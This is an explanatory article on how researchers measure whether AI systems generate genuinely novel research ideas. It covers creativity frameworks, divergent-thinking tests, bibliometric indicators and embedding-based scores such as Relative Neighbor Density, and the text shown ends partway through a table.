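# Measuring whether AI systems can generate genuinely novel research ideas

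## What does it mean for a research idea to be new?

A research idea is a stated problem and a proposed way to attack it, before any results exist. Since about 2024, researchers have built AI systems that produce such ideas in large numbers, mostly using large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Some of these systems also run the experiments and write the papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. The novelty of such output is much harder to measure than its volume. Attempts to measure it draw on the psychology of creativity, bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications) and the methods computer scientists use to test AI models.

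### The parts of an idea

A full research idea has several parts. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from a language model with ideas from human experts. They asked both for a problem statement, a motivation, a proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. The problem, the method and the expected result matter most for novelty.

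A research idea can be new in some parts and old in others, so a single verdict of new or not new leaves out which parts are new. For example, a hypothetical beekeeper might propose to predict two days ahead when a colony will swarm by recording the hive and analyzing the sound with software that marine biologists wrote to pick out whale calls. Predicting swarms is an old problem, and listening to hives is an old method. Using whale-call software on bees may well be new, and so may getting two days' warning.

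Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, therefore judge novelty claim by claim. Their software splits a proposal into two or three claims on average, labels each as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result, and compares it with claims of the same type in earlier papers. They argue that most papers, including ones that people consider highly novel, have at least one contribution that is not new. To score the whole proposal, they give a problem a weight of 0.4 and a method 0.2, so the beekeeper's new method would count half as much as a new problem. They describe the weights as an assumption about AI research that other fields could change.

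### Novelty, value and feasibility

Novelty is how far an idea differs from what was already known or published. Value is how much it would contribute if it worked, and feasibility is whether someone could carry out the proposed steps with realistic means. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also separates these three questions. A plan to predict swarming from the price of copper would be new and easy to carry out, but worthless. A plan to cure every cancer with one pill would be valuable, but it is not new and nobody knows how to start. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) treats both novelty and value as necessary, since an idea with only novelty is arbitrary and one with only value is redundant.

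In the reviews of research proposals that Si and colleagues collected from 79 experts, scores for novelty and feasibility were almost unrelated. Their correlation was −0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation, so knowing that a reviewer found an idea new barely helps predict whether the same reviewer thought it feasible. The overall score was strongly correlated with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85) but only weakly with feasibility (0.10), so a high overall score is little evidence that a plan can be carried out.

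Idea-generating systems differ in the same way. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) ran five generators on 40 topics and had other language models rate the ideas from 1 to 10. When the generators ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the one from Si and colleagues' study produced the most original ideas (7.16) and the least feasible (4.37). The idea stage of The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from idea to paper, produced the least original (4.69) and the most feasible (7.90). But lower feasibility does not always bring a matching gain in originality. A single plain request to GPT-5.4 scored about as low on feasibility (4.38) as Si and colleagues' generator, but lower on originality (6.38).

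A new method does not necessarily perform well. Zhang and colleagues report that novelty ratings had almost no correlation (−0.06) with measured performance on MLRC-Bench, a test in which AI agents implement their own methods for seven machine-learning competitions. They point out that this does not make the novelty ratings wrong, because performance does not measure novelty.

### New to whom?

The standard vocabulary comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological"), or personally novel, if it is new to the person who had it, even if others had it before. An idea is H-creative (for "historical"), or historically novel, if nobody had ever had it before. Boden thought personal novelty was more important for explaining how minds work, since the same processes produce both kinds. Historical novelty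 matters more for science as a public enterprise, because even an impressive rediscovery adds little to what people know.

An idea can be new to the people who propose it without being new to history, as a case from mathematics shows. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, working with Liam Price and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, posted a proof for Problem 333 on a website that collects the open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that an LLM had solved on its own before any human. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out within hours that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. It is unclear whether the proof was also new to GPT-5.2, because the 1977 paper, or something that cites it, may have been in its training data.

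Boden also distinguishes three routes by which new ideas arise:

- **Combining** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Her examples include William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump and the model of the atom as a small solar system.
- **Exploring** moves through a "conceptual space", an accepted style of thinking with its own rules, to places nobody has visited. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go: the move was startling, but it obeyed the rules of the game.
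- **Transforming** changes the rules themselves. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, and on that assumption benzene could not be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the assumption and opened up a whole branch of chemistry.

Boden concedes that the border between exploring and transforming is blurred, because even a small rule change permits something that was impossible before. Combining can matter as much as either. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

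Boden's most useful point for measurement is that a computer can produce new combinations "until kingdom come", but it is difficult to produce and prune them so that many are worth having. She attributed this difficulty to computers lacking people's rich store of knowledge. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge, but the combinations still have to be pruned, and someone still has to check that the pruning worked.

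### A claim about the whole record

An idea is "genuinely novel" in the historical sense if nobody had it before. One earlier paper containing the idea refutes a claim of novelty, but a search that finds no such paper does not prove the claim. Earlier work that contains all or part of an idea is called prior art, a term from patent law.

No judge has read all the prior art. OpenAlex (2026), an open index of scholarship, counts 477 million works. Reading them without a break, at one minute each, would take about 900 years, and the index does not cover the letters, conversations and abandoned projects in which ideas also appear. Earlier results can be overlooked even in a small, carefully maintained part of the record. Quanta Magazine reports that in January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind described running its Gemini model on 700 conjectures marked as open on the Erdős website. The work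 produced four new solutions and uncovered forgotten existing solutions to nine more problems.

In practice, "new" means that the people or programs that searched for the idea found no earlier version of it. How reliable that judgment is depends on where they searched and whether they would have recognized the same idea in different words.

### How a language model produces ideas

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text until it can continue a passage one fragment of a word at a time. The simplest way to get an idea from it is to give it a written request, called a prompt. The model normally chooses each fragment with some randomness, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs, and a user can cheaply sample thousands of candidate ideas. Most idea generators also search the literature before this step and select among the candidates afterward.

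Si and colleagues describe their generator, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in enough detail to follow it through:

1. **Retrieving.** The model sends queries to Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers, collects up to 120 papers on the topic, and scores each for relevance and interest.
2. **Prompting and sampling.** Each prompt contains example ideas, ten papers drawn at random from the best-scoring ones, and the titles of the ideas so far, with an instruction to avoid repeats. The program collects 4,000 short ideas per topic.
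3. **Filtering.** A second program turns each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discards any idea too similar to an earlier one. About 200 of the 4,000 survive.
4. **Ranking.** The model compares the surviving proposals two at a time. The winner of each comparison gets a point, and after five rounds the proposals with the most points come out on top.

The 95% loss at the third step came from a 2024 model and will differ for others, but the underlying difficulty is more general. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that scoring each idea's novelty separately cannot reveal duplication across a pool. A thousand ideas may each look new compared with the published literature and still be variations on a handful of templates. Shahhosseini and colleagues also warn that relying heavily on retrieved papers pulls ideas toward well-covered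 topics.

Later systems extend this scheme. Some use several copies of a model that criticize and revise one another's proposals. Yu and colleagues built an agent that implements theories of creativity, including Boden's. Before it can submit a proposal, it has to make at least three permitted moves on a map of the literature, such as linking two unconnected findings through a new concept. The moves leave a record of how the idea came about, but they did not make the ideas consistently better than free-form revision did.

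### Training cutoff and repetition

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for example, lists a June 2026 cutoff for a model the company released on September 1, 2026. Without a search tool, such a model may propose an idea in October that was published in July.

Work from before the cutoff causes the opposite problem, because the model may repeat what it has read. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data exactly or almost exactly. But a match does not prove that the model memorized the passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that models can also produce passages word for word that were not in their training data, because some text is predictable. It proposes measuring how readily a model produces comparable text from outside its training data, and counting a passage as memorized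 only if the model produces it clearly more readily than that. Ideas are harder to check than passages, because a model can restate an old idea in new words.

A model's training cutoff matters for judging ideas as well as for generating them, because a model that has read a paper may recognize its idea instead of assessing it. Testers therefore prefer material from after the cutoff, but the date can be uncertain. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Liu and colleagues give January 2026. For their main tests, they used papers from after March 2026, which is later than both dates.

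### Terms of measurement

*Ground truth* is the answer that a measurement is checked against. When Si and colleagues tested their ranking step, the ground truth was whether a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected a paper. This records the reviewers' decision, which may differ from the paper's merit.

In *blind review*, the reviewers do not know who or what produced the idea. Writing style can reveal the source even after names are removed, so Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite all proposals in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

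An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to rate or compare ideas. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same idea as the ground truth, and guessing gives 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 71.4% on pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper.

*Rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree, ignoring the size of the gaps between them. It is 1 when the orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The LLM judges that Yu and colleagues used for originality and novelty had rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 with expert ratings. That agreement is real but weak, which is a reason to treat the originality scores above as rough.

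*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same idea agree. Reliable ratings can still be wrong. Si and colleagues warn that LLM judges might agree with one another more than people do while all responding to the same irrelevant feature of the text.

### Kinds of evidence

Kong and colleagues observe that an idea's worth is hard to judge when it is proposed, because it depends on experiments nobody has run. Evaluators therefore use substitutes, and *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that different substitutes measure different things. Carrying out the idea gives more direct evidence, but it is expensive, and the result also depends on the skill of whoever does the work. Of the 24 research systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examined in detail, only nine had any reported method for checking novelty.

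| Kind of evidence | What it involves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Computing a score from texts or citations | How unusual is the idea compared with a given collection of work? |
| Expert opinion | Specialists, or LLM judges in their place, rate the idea | Does it look new and worthwhile to someone who knows the field? |
| Prior art | Searching for earlier work that contains the idea | Has somebody already published it, or part of it? |
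| Execution | Carrying out the proposed steps | Does it work, and is the result worth having? |
| Later science | Comparing the idea with papers published after a set date | Did researchers go on to do the same thing? |
| Solved problems | Checking an AI system's answer to a recorded open question | Did the idea lead to a result that people had wanted and lacked? |

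## How has the creativity of machines been scored?

Computational creativity is the branch of AI research that studies programs whose behavior people would call creative in a human. Such programs have written poems, painted portraits, improvised music and invented mathematical concepts. Since about 2000, researchers have proposed several ways to score them. Some methods score what a program makes, while others examine how the program makes it or the impression it leaves on an audience. Researchers now also give language models creativity tests that psychologists developed for people.

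### Ritchie's criteria

Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, set out 18 formulas that score a program by its output alone. He reasoned that people usually judge human artists by their work, since nobody can observe an artist's thoughts. The formulas need four ingredients:

- **Results (R):** the items the program produced.
- **Inspiring set (I):** the existing examples that guided the program's construction.
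- **Typicality:** a rating from 0 to 1 of how far an item belongs to the intended kind. For a poetry program, this means how far the text is a poem at all.
- **Value:** a rating from 0 to 1 of how good the item is.

Human judges normally supply both ratings, but they do not rate novelty, because Ritchie expected them to compare an item with everything they knew. That would measure historical novelty, and he was interested in personal novelty. He instead derived novelty from whether an item lies outside the inspiring set and whether it is atypical.

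Most of the formulas are averages or shares. If A is the set of atypical results, G is the set of good results, and vertical bars count the members of a set, three of the most useful are:

- the share of results outside the inspiring set: 1 − |R ∩ I| / |R|
- the share of atypical results that are good: |A ∩ G| / |A|
- the share of new results that are both atypical and good: |(R − I) ∩ A ∩ G| / |R − I|

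Other formulas reward modest achievements, such as producing recognizable poems or reproducing much of the inspiring set. A program can score high on some formulas and low on others, and Ritchie meant evaluators to choose among them.

### A worked example

Suppose a program proposes 20 studies of honeybees, and its designer worked from ten published proposals. Two of the 20 repeat proposals from that inspiring set, so 18 of 20, or 90%, lie outside it. Bee researchers then rate all 20 (the numbers are invented):

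| Number of ideas | Typicality | Value | In the inspiring set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | No |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |

To compute the other two shares, the evaluator has to decide where "atypical" begins and where "good" begins. With both limits at 0.5, eight ideas are atypical and five of those are good. Other limits give very different results:

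| Atypical if typicality is at most | Good if value is at least | Atypical ideas that are good | New ideas that are atypical and good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 of 8 (0%) | 0 of 18 (0%) |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0 of 18 (0%) |

In the third row, the only good ideas left are the two copies. The same 20 ideas can therefore make the program's output look inventive or plagiarized.

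Scores for real programs change just as much with the threshold. Ritchie describes a test of WASP, a program that writes Spanish verse, in which volunteers rated 168 of its stanzas. When the threshold for a good stanza was 0.7, 24% passed. At 0.5, 50% passed, and at 0.3, 68% passed.

As a remedy, Ritchie suggests taking the limits from ratings of human work. Two researchers did this when they tested a melody generator, setting the limit for quality at the average rating of human compositions. Eight of the program's 21 melodies passed, compared with 16 under a lower limit. The equivalent for research ideas is to have the same experts rate human proposals alongside the AI system's.

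### What changes when the output is a research idea

WASP's inspiring set was a single 16th-century sonnet. A language model's would be its training data, which covers much of the written record and which developers rarely publish in full. Ritchie warned that formulas involving the inspiring set are hard to apply when nobody can define its extent.

Comparing a program's output with a smaller set, such as the papers it retrieves before writing, can show only that the program did not copy from that set.

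Even a complete list would not be enough, because the formulas count only exact matches. A model that restated old ideas in new words would score 100% for avoiding its inspiring set. Ritchie proposed counting anything within a chosen distance of a known item as a repeat. The evaluator would then need a way to measure the distance between two ideas and would have to choose another limit.

Value ratings are also a problem, because a judge can assess a finished poem by reading it, but rating the value of a research proposal is partly a forecast. Kong and colleagues report that generated ideas often look promising but weaken once somebody implements them.

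Typicality transfers more easily, since experts can tell whether a text is a research proposal. But it was informative in 2007 because programs often failed to produce recognizable poems or jokes, whereas current language models rarely fail to produce something that reads like a proposal.

Ventura exposed a further weakness with a thought experiment in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*. He imagined a program called RASTER that fills a grid with random black and white dots, compares each grid with a random picture from the web, and outputs the grid only if the two nearly match. Everything it eventually outputs is a recognizable picture. Only three of Ritchie's criteria apply meaningfully, and RASTER passes all three.

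Ventura was sure that RASTER is not creative, and suggested adding a measure of efficiency, the share of its output that a program keeps. The idea generator of Si and colleagues would score at most about 5% on this measure, since it discarded the rest as near-repeats. It is debatable whether a low score should count against an idea generator. Sorting out the discarded ideas takes little effort if a program can do it reliably, but a great deal if experts have to read them.

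Ventura also said that the web pictures were not RASTER's inspiring set, because they did not guide its search. Training data does guide what a language model writes, so by the same reasoning all of it belongs to the model's inspiring set.

### Wiggins: creativity as search

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, turned Boden's account of exploring and transforming into a formal description of the process. It starts with a universe of all possible concepts, finished or unfinished. Three sets of rules then do separate jobs:

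1. **Membership rules** pick out the concepts that belong to an accepted style or field.
2. **Search rules** describe how a particular creator gets from one concept to the next.
3. **Evaluation rules** pick out the concepts worth having.

Wiggins compares an expert organist with a beginner, both harmonizing tunes in the style of Bach. They share the same membership rules, but the expert has much better search rules. A field's rules can therefore allow a concept that a given creator is unable to reach.

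Transformation can change either of the first two sets of rules. Kekulé changed the membership rules for everyone when he allowed rings of carbon atoms, while a student who learns a new technique changes only their own search rules. Wiggins treats both changes as searches through possible sets of rules.

Wiggins disputes Boden's view that transformation, which changes the rules, is the more significant kind of creativity. A rule change might admit just one new concept of little interest, while a search within the old rules might turn up something extremely hard to find. On this view, a research idea can be an important discovery without overturning a field's assumptions.

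The framework also names different ways of failing. In "generative uninspiration", the field contains valuable ideas but the creator's search never reaches them, and the usual remedy is to change the search. In "conceptual uninspiration", the accepted field contains nothing of value, so a better search within it cannot help. "Aberration" means producing concepts outside the accepted field, some of which may be valuable.

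These distinctions could help explain why an idea generator keeps repeating itself. But the framework does not produce a score, and applying it exactly requires explicit written rules, which nobody can yet extract from a language model. Wiggins concedes that the different kinds of change often look the same to an outside observer.

### Colton: skill, appreciation and imagination

*Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems* (Colton, 2008) argues against judging a program's creativity by its output alone. Colton imagines two similar paintings of dots. One artist placed and colored each dot to represent a friend, while the other placed dots at random. Colton thinks a buyer could reasonably want only the first painting.

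He therefore proposed a "creative tripod", under which a program counts as creative only if people can see skill, appreciation and imagination in how it behaves. AARON, the artist Harold Cohen's painting program, fails on appreciation because it could not judge the value of its own pictures, and Cohen chose which ones to keep.

Colton's closest example to research is HR, his own program for inventing mathematical concepts and conjectures. Starting with only the ability to multiply two numbers, HR took ten minutes to reach a conjecture about refactorable numbers, which are numbers divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, nine is refactorable because it has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by three.

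HR conjectured that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. The proof is short. A refactorable number is divisible by the number of its divisors, so if it is odd, it must have an odd number of divisors, and only perfect squares do. Colton classed the concept of refactorable numbers as personally novel, but believed the conjecture was historically novel.

The tripod is easy to satisfy because it measures the audience's impression of a process. Colton used it to evaluate his own programs. Ventura argued that even RASTER passes, because it searches at random (imagination), checks its results (appreciation) and outputs only recognizable pictures (skill). Most idea generators would also pass, since they sample many ideas and then rank them.

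The argument about paintings also applies poorly to science. An account of how a program reached an idea may help show whether the program copied it, but the idea still isn't new if someone else had it first.

### Jordanous: state the definition first

Jordanous (2012), in *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems*, found that only a third of 75 programs that their makers presented as creative had been evaluated for creativity. Colton's tripod appeared in five of the papers and Ritchie's criteria in four.

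Her own procedure, SPECS, has three steps:

1. State what creativity means, first in general and then in the program's own domain.
2. Turn that definition into separate standards.
3. Test the program against each standard and report the results.

For the first step of SPECS, Jordanous offers 14 components of creativity, derived from 694 words that appear unusually often in academic writing about creativity. The components include originality, value, domain competence, social interaction, and persistence. Depending on the definition of creativity used, SPECS can cover product, process, and impression together.

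Jordanous tried SPECS on four programs that improvise music. People who knew about improvisation gave the most weight to social interaction, domain competence, and emotional involvement, and less to the resulting music. She also asked 111 people directly how creative the programs were. Their opinions varied so much that she concluded there was no ground truth. Most methods agreed on which programs were the most and least creative, but not on the order of the other two.

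A version of SPECS for research would need quite different weights, since emotional involvement matters little to whether an idea is new. It would mainly help by making evaluators say whether they mean novelty, value or something else by creativity. But it leaves the choice of tests to them, so it does not show how to test an idea's value before there are results.

The field never settled on a standard. In a survey of evaluation methods, Lamb (2018) warned that many proposals might not be reliable or valid. *Should we pursue SOTA in Computational Creativity?* (Jordanous, 2022) reports that researchers now seldom use Ritchie's criteria, which critics faulted for ignoring the process and requiring agreement on the limits. The paper recommends shared benchmarks for particular domains but warns that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

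### Amabile: agreement without a definition

Unlike SPECS, the psychologist Teresa Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, published in 1982, gives judges no definition of creativity. People who know the field rate a set of works independently and in random order, comparing the works with one another instead of with an outside standard. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that researchers can check whether the judges were simply calling well-made works creative. If the judges agree closely enough, their average rating becomes the score.

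Expert ratings measure how much a product impresses experts, and they are easy to apply to research ideas. The blind review by Si and colleagues was similar, but its reviewers scored novelty, excitement and feasibility separately.

The method depends on experts sharing a standard they have not spelled out. Several of the people Jordanous surveyed were uncomfortable without a definition and asked for one. Experts can also agree and be wrong. If they had all overlooked Erdős's 1977 paper, they would have agreed that the 2025 proof for Problem 333 solved an open question. Judges also compare works within one batch, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

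### Divergent-thinking tests

In the 1950s the psychologist J. P. Guilford popularized the study of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. The best-known test is the Alternative Uses Task, in which test-takers list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Scorers typically count the answers (fluency), count the categories they fall into (flexibility), and rate how unusual they are (originality). In a newer test, the Divergent Association Task, test-takers name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a computer measures how far apart their meanings are.

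Even for people, the scores correlate only weakly with creative achievement, at about 0.22 in a 2008 meta-analysis by Kyung Hee Kim.

In 2025 Jennifer Haase, Paul Hanel and Sebastian Pokutta gave both tests to 14 language models. On the uses test, every model scored higher on average than the average person, but only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers. In a study published in January 2026, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared models with 100,000 people on the noun test. Some models beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people did better than any model. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies.

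Neither study examined whether the scores predict the quality of a model's research ideas, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Haase and colleagues found no improvement in the scores over the previous 18 to 24 months, a period in which models became much better at mathematics and programming. Fluency scores mean little when a program can list a thousand uses for a brick. The tests also don't require that an answer work, and the well-known tests appear all over the web, so training data probably includes many sample answers.

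LiveIdeaBench, a benchmark that Kai Ruan and colleagues first released in December 2024, applies this tradition to science. A model proposes ideas from a single scientific keyword, and a panel of other language models judges them. The scores cover originality, feasibility, clarity, fluency and flexibility. The team tested more than 40 models on 1,180 keywords from 22 fields and found that scores on tests of general ability predicted the results poorly. QwQ-32B-preview, a fairly small open model, did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored far higher on general tests.

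One explanation is that having ideas is a separate skill from solving test problems. Another is that the judges responded to something other than the merit of the ideas, such as their wording. The benchmark cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because its scores are based on language models' opinions, without a search for earlier papers or a trial of the ideas. A single keyword also leaves out much of what researchers start from, including known results, failed attempts and the equipment they have.

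## Can novelty be computed from texts and citations?

Bibliometric indicators score novelty using a paper's references, later citations or wording, without human or language-model judges. Researchers designed most of them for published papers, and several need information that a new research idea lacks.

### Unusual and first-time combinations

In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues scored 17.9 million papers by how unusual their references were. They treated a reference list as a record of the knowledge that went into a paper, and looked for journals that researchers seldom cite together. For each pair of journals in a list, the calculation has three steps:

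1. Count how often papers from that year cite the two journals together. This is the observed number.
2. Shuffle the citations by computer several times, so that every paper keeps its number of references but cites different works. Count the pair again each time. The average is the expected number.
3. Compute z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation, where the standard deviation measures how much the shuffled counts vary.

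Suppose papers cite a bee journal together with a journal of whale acoustics 4 times, while the shuffled records give an average of 20 with a standard deviation of 5. Then z = (4 − 20) / 5 = −3.2, so the pair is rarer than expected by chance. If papers cite the bee journal with an insect journal 900 times, and the shuffled records give an average of 300 with a standard deviation of 20, then z = 30 and the pair is very conventional.

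Uzzi and colleagues used the median z-score of each paper's pairs to measure how conventional the paper was overall, and the 10th-percentile z-score to measure how unusual its most unusual pairs were. Papers that were conventional overall but had a few unusual pairs became highly cited about twice as often as the average paper.

Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) set a stricter condition. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs with less in common:

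novelty = sum of (1 − similarity) over all new pairs

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is high when other papers cite each of the two journals alongside the same other journals. If a bee paper makes one new pair with a whale journal (similarity 0.1) and another with an audio engineering journal (similarity 0.6), it scores (1 − 0.1) + (1 − 0.6) = 1.3. Only about 11% of papers made any new pair. The three researchers also required that later papers reuse a pair within three years. This removes accidental pairs, but it means nobody can compute the score when a paper is published.

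Both indicators describe a paper's sources, which are an imperfect guide to its contribution. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture used algebraic number theory to solve a problem in geometry, but general mathematics journals publish work on both subjects, so its references could look ordinary. Many references also matter little. In a survey of about 9,000 academics by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, more than half of the cited works had only slightly influenced the respondents who cited them.

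### The disruption index

The disruption index measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised it for patents in 2017, and Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied it to papers in 2019. It sorts later papers into three groups:

- **A** cite the paper but none of its references.
- **B** cite the paper and at least one of its references.
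- **C** cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is D = (A − B) / (A + B + C), and it runs from −1 to 1. With 10 papers in group A, 4 in B and 26 in C, D = (10 − 4) / 40 = 0.15.

A low score does not mean that a paper is unimportant. Wu and colleagues computed −0.58 for a celebrated 1995 paper on making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted 70 years earlier. Researchers who cited the paper usually cited its predecessors too. The measure also works poorly for simultaneous discoveries, because if the later of two papers cites the earlier one, every paper that cites both falls into group B for the later paper. Physics World's *Have you published a disruptive paper?* (2026) describes a machine-learning measure, applied to 55 million papers, whose developers say it handles such cases better.

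Missing data can produce a perfect score. If a database lacks a paper's references, groups B and C are empty, and a single citation gives D = 1 / 1 = 1. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk used the index to argue that papers had become less disruptive over several decades, but critics attributed much of the decline to missing references. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not fully resolved.

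### What still works for a new idea

Nobody has cited a newly generated idea, so groups A and B are empty. If the idea lists references that other papers cite, D is 0/C, which equals 0, the same score as a paper with equal numbers in A and B. If it lists no references, D is 0/0, which is undefined.

The journal-pair indicators need only a reference list. An idea generator could supply one, but the list might have little to do with the idea. Si and colleagues' generator picks the papers in each prompt partly at random, so a score based on those papers would partly reflect chance. A developer could also raise the score by adding an irrelevant reference. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, Chen and Zhang (2026) measure the novelty of generated ideas from their text, because such ideas have no citation history.

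| Indicator | What it needs | Usable for a new idea? |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual journal pairs | References | Only if the idea lists its sources |
| First-time journal pairs | References, plus three years of later papers in the original version | Only if the idea lists its sources, and without the reuse condition |
| Disruption index | References and later citations | No |
| Distance between references | Text of the cited works | Only if the idea lists its sources |
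| Distance to earlier papers | Text of the idea and a collection of papers | Yes |
| Relative Neighbor Density | Text of the idea and a collection of papers | Yes |

### Distance between meanings

Text measures usually start from an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between two lists a and b is the cosine distance:

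distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a drawn as an arrow. Real embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose three texts have embeddings (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), all of length 1. The distance between the first two is 1 − (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.04, so they mean nearly the same thing. The third text is 0.4 from the first and 0.2 from the second.

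In 2021 Sotaro Shibayama, Deyun Yin and Kuniko Matsumoto applied this to reference lists. They measured the distance between every pair of works a paper cites and used a value from the upper end of those distances as the paper's novelty score. If the three texts above were a paper's references, the largest distance would be 0.4. This method no longer treats a whole journal as one subject, but it still works only on texts that have references.

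For an idea without references, an evaluator can measure the distance from the idea to earlier papers. One version uses only the distance to the closest paper, and another averages the distances to the closest five.

### Relative Neighbor Density

Plain distances are hard to compare between fields, because papers in some fields lie closer together than in others. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, therefore compare how crowded an idea's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbors' surroundings are. Their measure, Relative Neighbor Density (RND), works as follows:

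1. Find the 100 papers closest to the idea. These are its neighbors.
2. Compute the average distance from the idea to its 50 closest papers.
3. Compute the same average for each of the 100 neighbors.
4. The score is the percentage of neighbors whose average is no larger than the idea's.

An idea scores high if its surroundings are emptier than those of most of its neighbors. This example uses five neighbors and invented distances:

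| Idea | Its average distance | Its neighbors' average distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict swarming from hive temperature | 0.15 | 0.14, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25 | 20 |
| Predict swarming with whale-call software | 0.30 | 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28, 0.35 | 80 |
| "Invert the queen's Tuesday by weighing the grammar of honey" | 0.60 | 0.20, 0.24, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38 | 100 |

Wang and colleagues tested RND without asking experts. They counted recent papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and the journal *Nature Medicine* as novel, and older, highly cited papers from both as not novel. They then computed AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel paper outscores a randomly chosen older one. Guessing gives 0.5, and RND reached 0.82 for computer science and 0.77 for medicine.

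RND's advantage appeared in the test that compared new medical papers with old computer science papers. RND still scored 0.80, while the score for average distance to the closest five papers fell to 0.36, worse than guessing. The new medical papers usually lay closer to their neighbors than the old computer science papers did, so plain distance ranked the medical papers as less novel.

Wang and colleagues concede that the test is easier than the real task because it contains no borderline cases. The test also fails to separate novelty from age. Its "non-novel" papers include *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the design behind today's language models. That paper was very novel in 2017, and many similar papers surround it now because so many researchers followed it. A score could do well on this test just by separating famous old papers from recent ones.

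The comparison with neighbors also, by design, makes RND scores follow the same distribution in every field, so they cannot show that one field is producing more new ideas than another.

### Strange wording and nonsense

The sentence about the queen's Tuesday gets the top score because the formula doesn't check whether a text makes sense. An embedding program gives coordinates to any string of words, and a meaningless sentence may have no close neighbors because nobody has published anything like it. Unfamiliar vocabulary can have a similar but milder effect, since an old idea described in another field's terms may land far from the papers that already contain it.

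Distance is therefore more useful for finding repeats than for confirming novelty. A very small distance is good reason to suspect an idea is old, but a large one may mean the idea is new, badly worded, off the subject or meaningless, and somebody has to read it to find out which. Bao and colleagues found that such measures barely track experts' judgments.

### Testing an indicator by moving the pool

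There is no agreed list of correct novelty scores to test an indicator against. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) instead keeps a paper the same, changes the pool of earlier papers it is compared with, and checks whether the score moves in the right direction. The score should fall when the pool contains more of the paper's content, rise when the pool becomes less relevant, and fall when the pool becomes more recent.

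They tested this on ten topics in AI research, with 100 papers from each. The table shows the share of papers for which two text measures moved in the correct direction. A random score would move in the correct direction about half the time.

| Change to the pool | Correct response | Distance to closest paper | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | Fall | 100% | 99% |
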